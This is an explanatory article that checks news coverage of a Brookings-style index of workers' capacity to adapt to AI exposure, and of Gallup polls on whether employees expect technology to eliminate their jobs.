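Transferability of *i* = Σ (jobs in *j* × similarity of *i* and *j* × growth of *j*) ÷ Σ (jobs in *j* × growth of *j*)

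"Growth" is 1 plus the government's projected growth rate for 2024–2034. Sharing a skill profile with a large, growing occupation therefore raises the score more than sharing one with a small, shrinking occupation.

To combine the four parts, the researchers converted each into a *z*-score, which is the number of standard deviations above or below the average:

Combined score = (*z* savings + *z* skills + *z* job market − *z* share aged 55+) ÷ 4

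Finally, they ranked the occupations from 0 to 1, weighting each by its number of workers. Secretaries and administrative assistants (except legal, medical and executive ones) scored 0.14, so their average capacity to adapt exceeds that of only 14% of workers. Marketing managers scored about 1.00. The two occupations are almost equally exposed to AI, at 59% and 60%.

Of the 37.1 million workers in the quarter of the workforce most exposed to AI, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-median adaptive capacity and 6.1 million are in the lowest quarter for capacity. If exposure and capacity were unrelated, about 9.3 million would be in that lowest quarter, so Manning's reassuring remark to the AP fits the data.

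The 6.1 million work in ten occupations. General office clerks (2.5 million) and the secretaries mentioned above (1.7 million) make up more than two-thirds of them, and medical secretaries add another 831,000. The total depends on the cutoff. Receptionists, with a score of 0.30, fall just outside the lowest quarter. Including them and three other occupations with scores of about 0.30 would raise the total to 7.4 million.

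O'Brien and Sanders described these workers as older and concentrated in smaller cities such as university towns and state capitals. The index includes age and local job markets, so the researchers partly selected for those traits. The concentration is also weak, since these workers make up between 3.1% and 5.2% of the workforce in nine out of ten metropolitan and smaller urban areas. Places like Laramie, Wyoming, have the highest shares, but big cities have the largest numbers, which O'Brien and Sanders don't mention in their AP story.

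Manning and Aguirre write that exposure can't show who will be displaced, and that AI may make some exposed workers more productive instead. They do not predict that 6.1 million people will lose their jobs. TechSpot blurred the distinction between exposure and job loss by describing the workers as heavily exposed to "AI automation". In a companion article, Brookings argued that forecasts of AI's effects on work should account for differences in adaptive capacity.

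Exposure to AI isn't the same as use. Manning and Aguirre cite an estimated correlation of about 0.67 between an occupation's predicted exposure and its workers' actual use of AI. That link is fairly strong, but it still allows for highly exposed occupations that use little AI, so some of the 6.1 million workers may rarely use it. Their jobs could still be at risk, because an employer can buy software that takes over a clerk's tasks without the clerk ever using it.

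The index has weaknesses. It gives all four parts equal weight for simplicity, its savings figures can come from as few as 15 respondents per occupation, and an occupation's average hides large differences between workers. It also relies on past experience of job loss. If AI changed many occupations at once, skills that are easy to transfer today might not help workers find new jobs.

### Do workers expect to lose their jobs?

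The AP's January story had a reassuring subheading, "Few workers are concerned about AI replacing them". In a 2025 Gallup survey, half of employees said it was "not at all likely" that new technology, automation, robots or AI would eliminate their job within five years. That share had fallen from about six in ten in 2023.

In 2025, Gallup reported that 15% of employees thought they were very or somewhat likely to lose their jobs, the same as in 2023 and 2024, so the fall did not mean that more people expected job loss. If the remaining employees answered between "somewhat likely" and "not at all likely", that middle group grew from about 25% to 35%. Many workers had become less certain that their job was safe but did not yet expect to lose it.

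By February 2026, the share who thought it likely had risen three points to 18%. Chance alone would not normally produce a change that large, even if only 10,000 people answered the question each time, which would give a margin of error of about ±1.5 points. O'Brien and Sanders called the rise an "uptick in alarm", and TechRadar found the 18% "shocking", though in January the AP had described nearly the same share as "few". "Alarm" is too strong a word for most of these workers. Makridis reports in *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do* that only about 3% to 4% of employees said "very likely" in most of the surveys since 2023.

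The question also covers technology in general, not only AI. In 2025, 21% of retail employees thought they were likely to lose their job to technology, the same share as in the technology industry, although retail employees use AI the least. They may have been thinking of self-checkout machines or warehouse robots. Walinski, who told the AP he was "not at all worried", works in one of the industries where this expectation was most common.

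Among employees whose organization had adopted AI, 23% thought they were likely to lose their job. Since those organizations employed 41% of workers, the share among other workers must have been about 15%. Makridis found that frequent users were more than twice as likely as less frequent users to fear losing their job within five years. He writes that AI use "raises anxiety", but people whose tasks suit AI have more reason both to use it and to worry about it, so it is unclear whether using AI causes the anxiety.

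His finding does undermine the phrase "AI resisters who smell their own extinction" in Fortune's headline for the AP's April story. Scott Segal, the only interviewee who expected AI to replace him, uses it regularly. His backup plan is a business that would escort patients between medical appointments. O'Brien and Sanders themselves wrote that fear of losing one's job was less of a reason for avoiding AI than the others they listed.

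In September 2026, Gallup's *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reported that 27% of workers worried that technology could make their job obsolete, up seven points in a year. The difference between this figure and the 18% from February doesn't show that fear rose in between, because the two figures come from different questions and different surveys.

| | Job elimination | Obsolescence |
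|---|---|---|
| What Gallup asks | How likely it is that new technology, automation, robots or AI will eliminate your job | Whether you worry that your job will become obsolete because of technology |
| Period | Within five years | "In the near future" |
| Method | Web survey of more than 20,000 employees | Telephone poll of about 500 employed adults |
| Earlier results | 15% in 2023, 2024 and 2025 | 22% in 2023, 20% in 2025 |
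| Latest result | 18% in February 2026 | 27% in August 2026 |

People can worry about something they consider unlikely, as many do about a house fire, or expect something without worrying about it. A cashier who plans to retire in two years may think a machine will take over her job and not mind. The obsolescence question (wording in Gallup, 2023) also allows only "worried" or "not worried", so someone with mild concerns has to pick one.

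The telephone poll is much less precise. Gallup (2026) interviewed 507 employed adults and put the maximum margin of error at ±6 points. If the 2025 poll was about the same size, the margin for the change between the two years is roughly ±7 points, as large as the rise. The news agency dpa-AFX called the 27% "a new high" in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs To Technology* (2026), but it was five points above the 2023 result, a difference that could be due to chance. The web survey's smaller rise, from 15% to 18%, is stronger evidence that workers have become more pessimistic.

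Answers change even more when a pollster asks about the whole economy. In a March 2026 Fox News poll, which O'Brien and Sanders cited in April, about six in ten registered voters thought AI would eliminate more jobs than it created over the next five years. Yet about seven in ten employed voters were "not very" or "not at all" concerned that AI could eliminate their own jobs.
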